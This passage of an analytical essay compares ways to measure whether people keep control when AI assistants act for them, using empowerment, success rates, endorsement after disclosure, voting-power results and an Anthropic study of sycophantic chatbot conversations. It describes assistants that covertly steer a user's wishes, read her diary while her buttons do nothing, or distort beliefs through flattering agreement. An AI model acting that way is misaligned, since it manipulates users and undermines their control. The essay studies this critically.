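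Shaped fails this standard if Ana would reject the steering once she knew about it, which is natural to assume if the assistant steered her covertly. But if she had asked the assistant months ago to make her more sociable, it would have been helping her with character planning, and she might well endorse the result. The other standards can't distinguish between these two cases.

In Guesser, Ana might be relieved that she no longer has to make four small decisions a day, or upset that her diary is being read and that her button presses do nothing. The buttons, the diary and the success rate would be the same in either case.

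### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), the largest study to use a definition of this kind, examined conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, and it used its own models to do it.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. In the example given for this definition, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would make her beliefs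 inaccurate. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, which would make her value judgment inauthentic. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, so that her action no longer matches her values.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to disempowerment. For example, a user who regularly asks the chatbot whether she is a good person shows moderate potential for distorted value judgments, and one who hands over decisions across many parts of her life shows severe potential for distorted actions. The researchers also looked for actual disempowerment, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

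The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three kinds of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

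| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made inauthentic value judgments | None found |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. The chatbot rarely invented anything outright. It most often distorted beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already thought.

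To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only in severe cases. With only one human rater, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

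The check can't establish rates as low as those in the table. About 7% of the sample reached Opus 4.5. If it had wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, the mistakes would amount to 0.07% of the sample, nearly the whole reported rate. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. The first model also made the opposite error. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise, and they think actual disempowerment is probably more common than they found, since people who regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot.

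Sharma and colleagues used a different dataset to find out how users felt about such conversations: more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which a user had actually adopted false beliefs also received a higher share than average. Those showing actual distortion of value judgments or actions scored well below average, partly because the classifier often recognized these cases by the user's regret.

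These results show that immediate approval is a poor substitute for reflective endorsement, since people liked many of the conversations that the classifier flagged. They don't show that users prefer to lose control, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The study also didn't measure reflective endorsement. Nobody told the users how the chatbot might have influenced them or asked for their opinion a week later. Someone who delegated a difficult message might have been just as happy with it after a month's thought. Sharma and colleagues recommend adding interviews and following people across several conversations.

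### Disempowerment without a loss of capacity

Sharma and colleagues state that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities." They count the woman whose AI-drafted comment misstates her views as disempowered, even though she could have written her own and still has that ability the next day. Anyone who equates control with capacity has to disagree. She could have submitted any comment she liked, so her empowerment in bits, her causal influence and her achievable set are unchanged.

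By this standard, a person can also be less disempowered than measures of capacity suggest. Sharma and colleagues hold that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values, although he would score low on every measure of capacity. They also see no disempowerment in losing the skill of navigating by the stars once GPS is available, although a test of what the navigator could reach with the GPS switched off would show a large loss.

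A defender of capacity measures can reply that failing to use a power is different from lacking it, and that the woman had control over her comment but used it carelessly. This seems right about a single comment that she could have checked in a minute. It is less convincing when a person doesn't check because the assistant has given her false beliefs. If the assistant has falsely convinced Ana that her sister no longer wants to see her, Ana won't press the visit button, and no test of the button will reveal why, because it still works nine times in ten.

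Part of the conflict comes from using one word for two things. Capacity measures describe potential control, while Sharma and colleagues mostly describe exercised control and also require that the person exercise it on true beliefs and authentic values. But elsewhere in the paper they write that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond", which is also a capacity, though it concerns a person's judgment and not her options. A study that compared their classifier's output with empowerment in bits might find no relationship even if both measures worked perfectly.

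### Asking, disclosing and asking again

To measure reflective endorsement directly, an auditor can follow a person's choices over time:

1. **Record the choice.** Pick some of her choices at random. Note what she chose, her reasons in her own words, and whether she approves of it now.
2. **Reconstruct the influences.** Use the assistant's logs to list its suggestions, the order in which it presented options, its defaults, the options it left out and the goals its makers gave it. Someone independent of the assistant should write this list.
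3. **Disclose them.** Show her the list and ask her to explain it back, to make sure she has understood it.
4. **Wait.** Fix the delay in advance, for example at one week, and keep the assistant from discussing the subject with her in the meantime.
5. **Ask again.** Ask separately about the choice, the wish behind it, the way she came to have that wish, and the arrangement as a whole. Where possible, offer her a real chance to undo the choice.
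6. **Compare.** Set her later answers beside her immediate approval.

The piano player loves music but resents how she came to it. The fifth step needs separate questions so that she can give a different answer about each.

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the disclosure, so some of them should answer again later without seeing the list. Suppose 100 people see the list and 100 don't, and 90% of each group approve of their choices at first. A week later, 60% of those who saw the list still approve, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Approval fell by 30 points among those who saw the list, and the disclosure accounts for 24 of those points, with a 95% range of about 12 to 36.

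Disclosure can change people's views. Ten users in a study by Kim and colleagues changed theirs after seeing an analysis of their own conversations, but they were judging who had contributed what, not whether they accepted it.

A list of influences may also make people suspicious regardless of what it contains. To test for this, the auditor could show a third group an equally long list of trivial influences, such as the color of the buttons. If they withdraw their approval just as often, the procedure is measuring their distaste for being studied.

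### The Relative Autonomy Index

Psychologists already have a survey instrument for a related quantity. Richard Ryan and James Connell introduced the approach behind the Relative Autonomy Index in 1989, in research on why schoolchildren do their work. Respondents rate how well different reasons explain something they do. There are four kinds of reason: outside pressure or reward (external), guilt or the wish to look good (introjected), a belief that the activity matters (identified), and enjoyment (intrinsic). A common formula weights the average rating for each kind:

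Index = −2 × external − 1 × introjected + 1 × identified + 2 × intrinsic

If Ana rates her reasons for evening walks as 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, her index is −4 − 3 + 5 + 12 = 10. The index can range from −18 to 18.

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences and not random error. For this index, it depends on how the four ratings vary together. Suppose each rating has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so that its error variance is 0.2. Multiplying each error variance by the square of the rating's weight and adding the results gives the index an error variance of (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) × 0.2 = 2. If the four ratings are unrelated, the index has a variance of 10 and a reliability of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If some people give high ratings to everything, so that each pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the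 index falls to 7 and its reliability to 0.71. If the only correlations are 0.5 between the external and introjected ratings and 0.5 between the identified and intrinsic ratings, the reliability rises to 0.86.

The same questionnaire can therefore be more reliable in one population than in another, so an auditor should calculate its reliability for the people in the study. Repeating the survey after a week or two is also useful, because a person's answers can be consistent with one another on one day and still change later.

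The index is quicker than the full procedure and, unlike a simple question about approval, it separates enjoyment from guilt. But it records only the reasons people are aware of. In Shaped, Ana would sincerely report that she listens to music because she enjoys it, so her score would be high. The index is more useful if she completes it both before and after the disclosure.

### Steered reflection and accepted dependence

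Even the full procedure assumes that Ana can step back and judge what the assistant has done to her. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, doubt that people can do this. They argue that AI systems can reshape what people intend, and that a person can still feel she has agency while the system increasingly determines what she does. In their simulations, AI agents that could affect a person's values changed them drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations used simple artificial learners, so they show that small, steady pressure can add up, but not how fast it would change a real person.

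Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems should increasingly take over evaluating human agency. Using such evaluations to validate a measure would be circular, because the AI system would supply the standard meant to check its own model of the person.

Steering can affect the judgments people make on reflection just as much as their everyday wishes. Most of the users in *Who's in Charge?* who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. An assistant that had persuaded Ana to want quiet evenings would probably also have persuaded her that they are good for her, and she might read the disclosure as a list of ways it had helped her. Her acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than her refusal would be. Rejecting the steering after months of it would show that some of her own judgment had survived, while accepting it would mean either that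 she truly agrees or that the steering has worked completely.

People can also knowingly accept having little control. A patient may leave every decision to a doctor, and a monk may take a vow of obedience. Sharma and colleagues don't regard such deference as disempowering in itself. Feminist philosophers have long debated harder cases, including what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls "excessive deference to the wishes of others". Some conclude that nobody who lives under another person's command is autonomous, however freely she chose that life. Critics usually reply that this would limit autonomy to ways of life the theorist approves of.

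Endorsement and control are different, however that debate is settled. If Ana accepts the delegation in Guesser, she endorses an arrangement in which her presses have no effect. In another house, she might have complete control over her evenings and resent having to choose. A weak correlation between empowerment and endorsement would therefore not prove that empowerment fails to track control, and a strong one could arise simply because most people like to have options.

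Endorsement is also slow and noisy to measure. Suppose people would still endorse 80% of their choices after disclosure. Estimating this to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent answers. Twenty people who each review one choice a week would need more than 12 weeks to provide them, and longer because one person's answers tend to be similar. By then, the company might have replaced the assistant. Mood and question wording would add noise, which limits how closely any measure could agree with the answers.

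### Endorsement as a condition

These problems suggest using endorsement as a condition an arrangement must meet, and measuring the amount of control separately. The auditor first checks whether the person still accepts the arrangement after disclosure and a delay. The auditor then reports the person's influence, success rate or achievable set either way, but presents the result as a gain for her only if she still accepts the arrangement.

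No single number could convey both corrected success and Ana's endorsement for Direct, Shaped and Guesser. Direct scores 0.675 on corrected success and passes the endorsement test. Shaped has the same score but fails the test if Ana rejects the steering. Guesser may pass, but it still scores zero, because Ana's acceptance doesn't give her control if the button does nothing.

Multiplying the success and endorsement figures instead would let an assistant make up for lost endorsement with extra success. For example, it might steer people towards goals that are easy for it to fulfil. If corrected success on their own goals rose from 0.4 to 0.8 while the share of people who endorse the arrangement fell from 90% to 50%, the product would rise from 0.36 to 0.40, and the steering would look like an improvement. A condition that required, say, 80% endorsement would rule it out.

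The 80% threshold is as arbitrary as the one for the achievable set, and a majority's approval shouldn't settle the matter for those who object. Where the auditor has enough answers from each person, it is better to apply the condition to each person separately. Some people, such as those with advanced dementia, can't complete the procedure. For them the auditor should record the condition as untested, not failed, because recording a failure would dismiss whatever control they have.

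A person can also fail the condition and still have some control. In Shaped, Ana can bring about a visit, just as an addict who hates his craving can buy the drug. She fails the condition because she has not accepted how the assistant has affected her use of that ability.

A person can be steered into accepting an arrangement, so the condition is better at ruling arrangements out than at certifying them. The auditor can add one check that doesn't rely on Ana's opinion. If she accepts the delegation in Guesser, the auditor can ask her to withdraw it for a day and then test whether the buttons work. If they still don't, she has accepted an arrangement she cannot leave.

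## Where the definitions agree and where they part

The table shows the result of every candidate standard for each of Ana's five arrangements. Influence is the effect of setting her button from outside, success is measured against her own goals, and the achievable set uses a threshold of 0.9.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Influence | Success | Corrected success | Achievable set | Endorsement after disclosure |
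|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.8 bits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 4 | Nothing hidden to reject |
| Swapped | 1.8 bits | 0.9 | 0 | −0.225 | 4 | She can reject the wiring |
| Guesser | 0 bits | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | Depends on whether she accepts the delegation |
| Lights | 3 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Depends on whether she minds |
| Shaped | 1.8 bits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 4 | Fails if she rejects the steering |

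Influence and the achievable set rank the arrangements in the same order as empowerment, with Lights first, Direct, Swapped and Shaped tied in the middle, and Guesser last. A researcher who used either of the first two as the standard would conclude that empowerment ranks control perfectly. Plain success puts Guesser first and Lights joint last with Swapped. Empowerment and plain success order six of the ten pairs of arrangements in opposite ways. In the other four, at least one of the two measures gives a tie, so there is no pair in which both rank the same arrangement higher.

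Most of the conflict disappears if we leave the lights out of the outcome description, which lowers empowerment in Lights to zero, and use corrected success, which lowers Guesser's score to zero. Empowerment and success then agree on four pairs and conflict on two, both involving Swapped. Direct and Shaped still differ only in the last column.

The five arrangements were designed to make the definitions disagree, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often the measures would conflict in ordinary homes. We can learn more from mathematical results about when one measure limits another.

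### A chain of bounds from success to empowerment

In a paper dated November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that success at goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee any success. They consider a person who has one of N possible goals, an assistant that doesn't know which one, and a fixed number of steps. They place two other quantities between success and empowerment.

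One is goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and everything that happens during those steps. It measures how much someone who watched only the outcomes would learn about what the person was trying to do. If the N goals are equally likely, it is at most log₂ N bits.

The other is directed information. It measures how much information the person's actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give, and adds this up over all the steps. It counts only the flow of information from actions to later states, whereas ordinary mutual information also counts the reverse flow, which arises when a person reacts to what she sees. For a single press, directed information equals effective empowerment, because it uses the person's actual behavior.

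Empowerment is then the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce. This version lets the person react as events unfold and counts the whole sequence of states, so it is at least as large as the original version, in which she fixes all her actions in advance and only the final state counts. The result is:

Floor from success ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

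The last inequality is the easiest to prove. Empowerment is the maximum over possible ways of acting, and a person's actual behavior is one of them, so its value can't exceed that maximum.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so outcomes can't contain more information about her goal than her actions transmit to them. The usual theorem doesn't apply when people react to events. Suppose the world is pure noise, and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched her goal. We can learn nothing about her goal from the states alone, but once we know her report, we can learn a lot about it from the first state. The proof therefore uses a result that the information theorist James Massey published in 1990 for channels with feedback.

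For the first inequality, imagine an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal came about. If people usually get what they pursue, this guess is usually right, and an observer who is usually right can't have much uncertainty left. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this exact. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the floor:

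Floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

The floor is zero if e is so high that guessing at random would do as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate e from Heitzig and Potham's individual power. With an exponent of 1 and no discounting, e is the average failure rate.

In Direct, e is 0.1 and N is 4, so the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. This equals the empowerment of the earlier panel on which a failed button produces one of the other three outcomes. The bound from Fano's inequality must hold in that case too, because the observer can't tell such a failure from success at a different goal. An exponent of 2 gives failures more weight and lowers the floor in Direct to about 1 bit.

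The next table shows the whole chain for three of Ana's arrangements, assuming that she wants the four outcomes equally often and that, in Lights, she leaves the lights alone whichever outcome she wants.

| Arrangement | Floor from success | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.37 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Swapped | 0 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits |
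| Lights | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The chain fails for Guesser because the proof requires an assistant that doesn't know the goal, and Guesser has read Ana's diary. Her wish can affect the outcome without passing through the buttons, so the outcomes carry 1.9 bits of information about it even though her empowerment is zero. The chain holds again if goals are assigned at random and kept out of the diary. Ana then succeeds about 24% of the time, which is within the 25% that someone with no influence can reach when there are four mutually exclusive goals.

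An auditor can use the chain as a one-way test. If a person is randomly assigned one of four such goals and reaches it 90% of the time, her empowerment over those outcomes must be at least 1.37 bits, so a tool that reports 0.5 bits is wrong. Empowerment only limits how high the success rate can be. By this formula, 1 bit allows a success rate of up to about 81%, but a person who can only switch perfectly between two of the four outcomes also has 1 bit and succeeds 50% of the time.

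The gap between goal revelation and empowerment consists of variation in a person's actions that is unrelated to her goal, such as occasionally pressing a random button, and capacity that she never uses. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to pursue them, however many bits her surroundings offer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an assistant maximizing empowerment is rewarded for enlarging this unused capacity.

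### High empowerment without success

The switchboard example from the first section shows how large the unused part can become. With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps. These eight distinguishable moves give 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The working goals are four rooms. She can enter one of them at the first, second or third step and then stays there, which gives 12 possible sequences. Waiting throughout brings the total to 13, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

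With the board, she can't reach any goal, and goal revelation is zero. With the rooms, she can reach every goal for certain, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. The other 1.70 bits come from her choice of when to enter, which doesn't affect any of the goals. More generally, the board has the higher empowerment whenever it has more switches than there are goals, and each further switch or step widens the gap. Comparing the achievable sets of whole sequences would also favor the board, by 512 to 13.

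The other example, a two-goal version of Swapped, separates goal revelation from success. The person's interface brings about the goal she pursues 90% of the time. The rest of the time it fails in a way that looks the same whichever goal she pursues, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone then swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but her success rate falls from 0.9 to 0 and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

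Revelation depends on the collection of outcome patterns that the goals produce. Swapping the connections only changes which pattern belongs to which goal, so it leaves revelation unchanged. Therefore, no quantity unaffected by such relabelling can guarantee any success. This rules out empowerment, influence and any achievable set that ignores what the person knows. The problem can also arise in practice, because the keys of a real interface can be permuted in the same way.

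Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor for goals that overlap, which they suggest calculating from the logs of deployed systems. It compares two rates. Let p be how often the person's goal comes about when she pursues it, and q how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal drawn at random. Then:

Goal revelation ≥ p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In Direct, p is 0.9 and q is 0.225, which gives 1.50 bits. The difference between p and q is 0.675, the same as Ana's corrected success. In Swapped, p is 0 and q is 0.225, which still gives 0.37 bits, because failing more often than chance is also informative. Anyone using this floor therefore needs to check that p is greater than q.

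Even that check would not be enough in Guesser. A log of Ana's own wishes and outcomes there gives a p of 0.95 and a q of about 0.24, so the floor is 1.70 bits even though her buttons do nothing. Anyone using the formula to monitor how much control people retain also needs evidence that the assistant has no other way of learning what they want.

### A simulation of 50,000 random situations

These examples are designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Each state was a table of random probabilities linking eight actions to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal.

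The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the proof and the code are right. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. These averages are low, since perfect control over five outcomes would give 2.32 bits. Most simulated actions had weak and unreliable effects.

They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

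| Measures compared | Average Kendall's τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

The last row matters most for validation. In this simulation, the floor rises exactly when the average success rate rises, so 0.58 is also the rank correlation between empowerment and success. About 79% of pairs had the same order on empowerment as on success, and 21% had the opposite order.

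The same state was best under different measures far more often than the 2% expected by chance among 50 states, and when it wasn't, the best state on one measure was often near the top on another. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Still, an assistant that picks the highest-scoring state would often choose differently depending on the measure. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

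The simulation's design favors agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and the person knows what each action does, so nothing resembles Swapped. Adding useless switches, or actions whose effects the person doesn't know, can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The states are also random, whereas an assistant trained to maximize empowerment would search for the unusual ones where the score is high. A correlation of 0.58 is therefore closer to a best case than an estimate for real assistants. Both quantities come from the same table of probabilities, so the simulation doesn't test whether either one describes a real person correctly.

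The theorems assume that the person has one goal throughout and that everyone can observe the full state of the world. The floor in the chain also requires the goals to be mutually exclusive and equally likely. If the success rates come from a model of the person, the result applies to her only as far as the model is accurate.

One of the paper's three human authors developed the questions and candidate results in a long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude then drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code, while the author directed the work and revised the prose. Fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini checked for mistakes, and the three human authors take full responsibility for the paper. One of the three, Jobst Heitzig, also helped devise individual power, the measure that does best in the comparison. Neither Claude's role nor Heitzig's is much reason to doubt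 the chain, which rests on short proofs from standard inequalities, or the two examples, which a reader can check by hand. The simulation results depend on the published code.

### Voting and the exact link between success and influence

Voting theorists have studied the relationship between success and influence for decades and found an exact formula for it in one case. Suppose Ana and two neighbors vote by majority on whether to play music in a shared garden. Each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others.

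Ana's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. She then always gets the result she voted for. When the other two agree, her vote makes no difference, and she is on the winning side half the time by coincidence. Her success rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same reasoning works for any number of voters and any ordinary voting rule:

Success = ½ + ½ × (chance of being decisive)

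The replaced-input test would measure the chance of being decisive. If someone set Ana's vote from outside, music would be 50 percentage points more likely after a yes than after a no. Under these conditions, success and influence can each be calculated from the other, so a researcher can use either as the standard.

*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) covers correlated votes. In one of its cases, a shared mood affects everyone. We draw a number between 0 and 1 at random, and each person votes yes with that probability. In another, everybody always votes the same way. The table gives the results for three voters and divides Ana's successes into those where she was decisive and those where she would have won anyway.

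| How people vote | Decisive | Successful but not decisive | Success | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| With a shared mood | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| All alike | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

As the votes become more alike, Ana's success rises and her influence falls. The contrast is sharper in a larger group. With 101 voters who share a mood, each person succeeds about 75% of the time and is decisive about 1% of the time, compared with about 54% and 8% when they vote independently.

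*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Real votes rarely meet this condition, which can fail even when no voter copies another. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, trace positive correlation among independent voters to the range of situations they face. An assistant that has learned Ana's tastes will likewise make choices that correlate positively with her wishes.

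A researcher who relied on voting records could miss the problem. Suppose the researcher defines influence as the difference in how often music plays after Ana's actual yes votes and her actual no votes. If she votes yes half the time, her success equals one half plus half of this difference, however correlated the votes are. When everyone votes alike, success and influence are both 1. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) distinguishes this conditional influence from ordinary influence and notes that the two are equal when votes are independent. The researcher could therefore find a perfect match between success and influence because both measure the same correlation. Setting some votes at random would reveal the mistake.

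Averages can hide differences even when the formula holds. If the garden had music only when all three voters wanted it, and they voted independently, Ana would get music one time in four when she voted for it and would always get quiet when she voted against it. Her success rate would be 0.625 and her chance of being decisive 0.25, as the formula requires, but neither number shows that she can always block music and can rarely get it.

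### Power and luck

The middle column of the voting table corresponds to an idea from the political theorist Brian Barry, who asked in 1980 whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying." Decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability, so success equals luck plus decisiveness. This equation holds however people vote, unlike the formula for independent votes.

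*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates the distinction between luck and power with two countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, which makes it luckier but not more powerful. In Barry's terms, Ana's 95% success in Guesser is all luck. Corrected success is Barry's decisiveness averaged over a family of goals, with the default input counted as not trying.

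Barry distinguished power from decisiveness, holding that a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome. A test of Ana's buttons in Direct measures her decisiveness when the assistant does not oppose her choices. If it does oppose them, buttons wired straight to the music player and the front door will still work, but buttons that send every press through the assistant may not. Both houses would have the same values in the first table, although only the one with direct wiring gives Ana power in Barry's sense.

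Lukes and Haglund object to separating power from luck so sharply. They criticize the political scientist Keith Dowding, who argues that some groups are "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they get what they want without acting. His example is capitalists under a government that depends on economic growth. Lukes and Haglund reply that chance is not a plausible explanation when a group's interests match the outcomes year after year. They argue that capitalists influence politicians' decisions simply by conducting business, and that unequal power keeps the arrangement in place.

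The objection applies to Ana as well. If the assistant serves her faithfully because she can cancel the subscription, her success in Guesser isn't mere luck, even though a week of random button presses would reveal no influence. A test that ran for several months and included cancelling among her actions might detect a good deal of influence. Dowding usefully replies that we can tell luck from power when someone's interests are challenged, because a person who was only lucky can't respond. This suggests testing what Ana can still achieve when the assistant's aims differ from hers.

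### Comparisons on which all monotone measures agree

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) builds this kind of opposition into a definition. He considers an AI adviser that can only talk, and first looks for comparisons of power that don't depend on the choice of measure.

He describes each position by its feasible set, which contains every pattern of future states and actions that the person could produce from there. Each pattern records how much time she would spend in each state and what she would do there, with later times counting for less. One position dominates another if its feasible set contains the other's. Equivalently, the best result available from the first position is at least as good as the best from the second, whatever the person values.

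A measure is monotone if enlarging the feasible set never lowers it. Monotone measures agree on any pair that dominance ranks, in that none reverses the order. Suppose someone removes the sleep button from Direct, and Ana has to press one of the other three. Every mixture of outcomes she can still produce was available before. Her empowerment falls from 1.8 to 1.43 bits, her achievable set from four outcomes to three, and her best possible success rate across the four goals from 0.9 to 0.675. Her influence stays at 0.9.

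Dominance is a sound basis for claims about gains and losses, but like Tarsney's comparison it leaves most pairs undecided. It ranks none of Ana's five arrangements above another when we compare them by the outcomes she can produce. Direct, Swapped and Shaped give her the same set of outcomes. Guesser delivers the day's wish with a probability of 0.95, which no button in Direct can match, but it offers no choice. Even Direct doesn't dominate Lights, because a button in Direct works 90% of the time, so it can't guarantee an evening on which nothing happens. Someone who wanted that above all would be better off in Lights.

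The agreement is also limited to measures of what the best possible behavior could achieve. Ana's actual success is 0.9 in Direct and 0 in Swapped, even though the feasible sets are the same. The agreement doesn't cover corrected success either, because that measure subtracts a default that the feasible set doesn't determine. Dominance therefore can't settle the dispute over Swapped, which is about what Ana knows.

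### Oberman's requirements and guaranteed value

To compare positions that dominance leaves unranked, a measure needs some further input. Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in his setting:

1. It should not depend on a probability distribution over possible goals.
2. It should measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. It should be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and it should equal the power of an agent that acts directly when the person follows every message.
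4. Subtracting one value from another should show how much less the person can now attain.

Turner and colleagues' POWER fails the first two requirements, because it averages over a distribution of rewards and gives a high score to a place where rewards arrive whatever one does. Empowerment meets the first two but fails the fourth, because a loss in bits doesn't show what the person can no longer attain. Oberman considers Heitzig and Potham's measures the closest to his own, but notes that the two designed theirs as objectives for an AI system to maximize, whereas he wants to analyze how an adviser with some other objective erodes a person's power.

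The first requirement would also exclude success averaged over a weighted set of goals. Oberman needs no weights because he assumes that the person has a single utility, a number for how much she values each state and action. But someone must still find out what she values.

His own measure is the value that a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

Guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of the value she gets]

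The person follows the adviser's messages a fixed share of the time and otherwise follows her own plan, which cannot depend on the messages. Suppose Ana, in Direct, takes the assistant's suggestion on 30% of evenings and presses the button for what she wants on the rest. An evening is worth 1 to her if she gets her wish and 0 if she doesn't. With perfect suggestions she averages 0.9. With the worst suggestions she gets her wish only on evenings when she ignores them, so she averages 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Her guaranteed value is 0.63 in both cases, because the definition assumes the worst suggestions the assistant could make, whatever it actually suggests.

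Oberman links this choice to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person isn't free if someone could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The choice also resembles Barry's idea that power is what remains in the face of opposition. If we extended the definition from messages to everything an assistant might do, Ana's guaranteed value in Guesser would be zero, since the assistant could ignore her wishes. It would also be zero in Direct if the assistant could disconnect the buttons. Anyone who applies the definition to an assistant that acts as well as talks must therefore decide which hostile acts to allow for, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of goal weights.

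Guaranteed value also shares some problems with other measures. It assumes the best possible plan, so it gives Ana full credit in Swapped. And if music played every evening whatever anyone did, a music lover's guaranteed value would be as high as possible, although she controlled nothing. Oberman's full definition avoids this by listing the guaranteed value for every possible utility, so the list would show how badly someone who wanted quiet would fare. If an auditor reduces the list to the person's own utility, a high value may again be due to luck. The auditor can then tell whether the assistant has left her worse off only by comparing her guaranteed value with what it would have been without the assistant.

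## What studies have found when they compared empowerment with a standard

The examples so far show how empowerment and control can differ, but not how often they do with real people and devices. Few experiments have tested this. Most compare empowerment with success at a task, and nearly all calculate effective empowerment or a simpler substitute.

### Recorded use of keyboards and eye trackers

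The broadest comparison involving people is several years old. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, looked for a way to judge an interface, such as a keyboard or an eye tracker, without knowing what its user was trying to do. They scored each interface by the mutual information between the user's command X and the change that followed, from state S to the next state S′:

Score = I(X; S, S′) = I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S)

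The term I(X; S′ | S) is effective empowerment over one step, the same quantity as the transfer entropy in Ligneul's definition of controllability. The term I(S; X) measures how much the command depends on the situation. Reddy and colleagues included it because they expected people to give more erratic commands when an interface confused them.

The researchers calculated the score for five datasets of recordings from four earlier projects, totalling more than 540,000 time steps. In the recordings, people typed by looking at buttons, used their gaze to steer a simulated robot arm towards a light switch or a bottle, or played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. They used both an ordinary interface and one that adapted to help them. The standard was task reward, such as typing accuracy or points for a safe landing.

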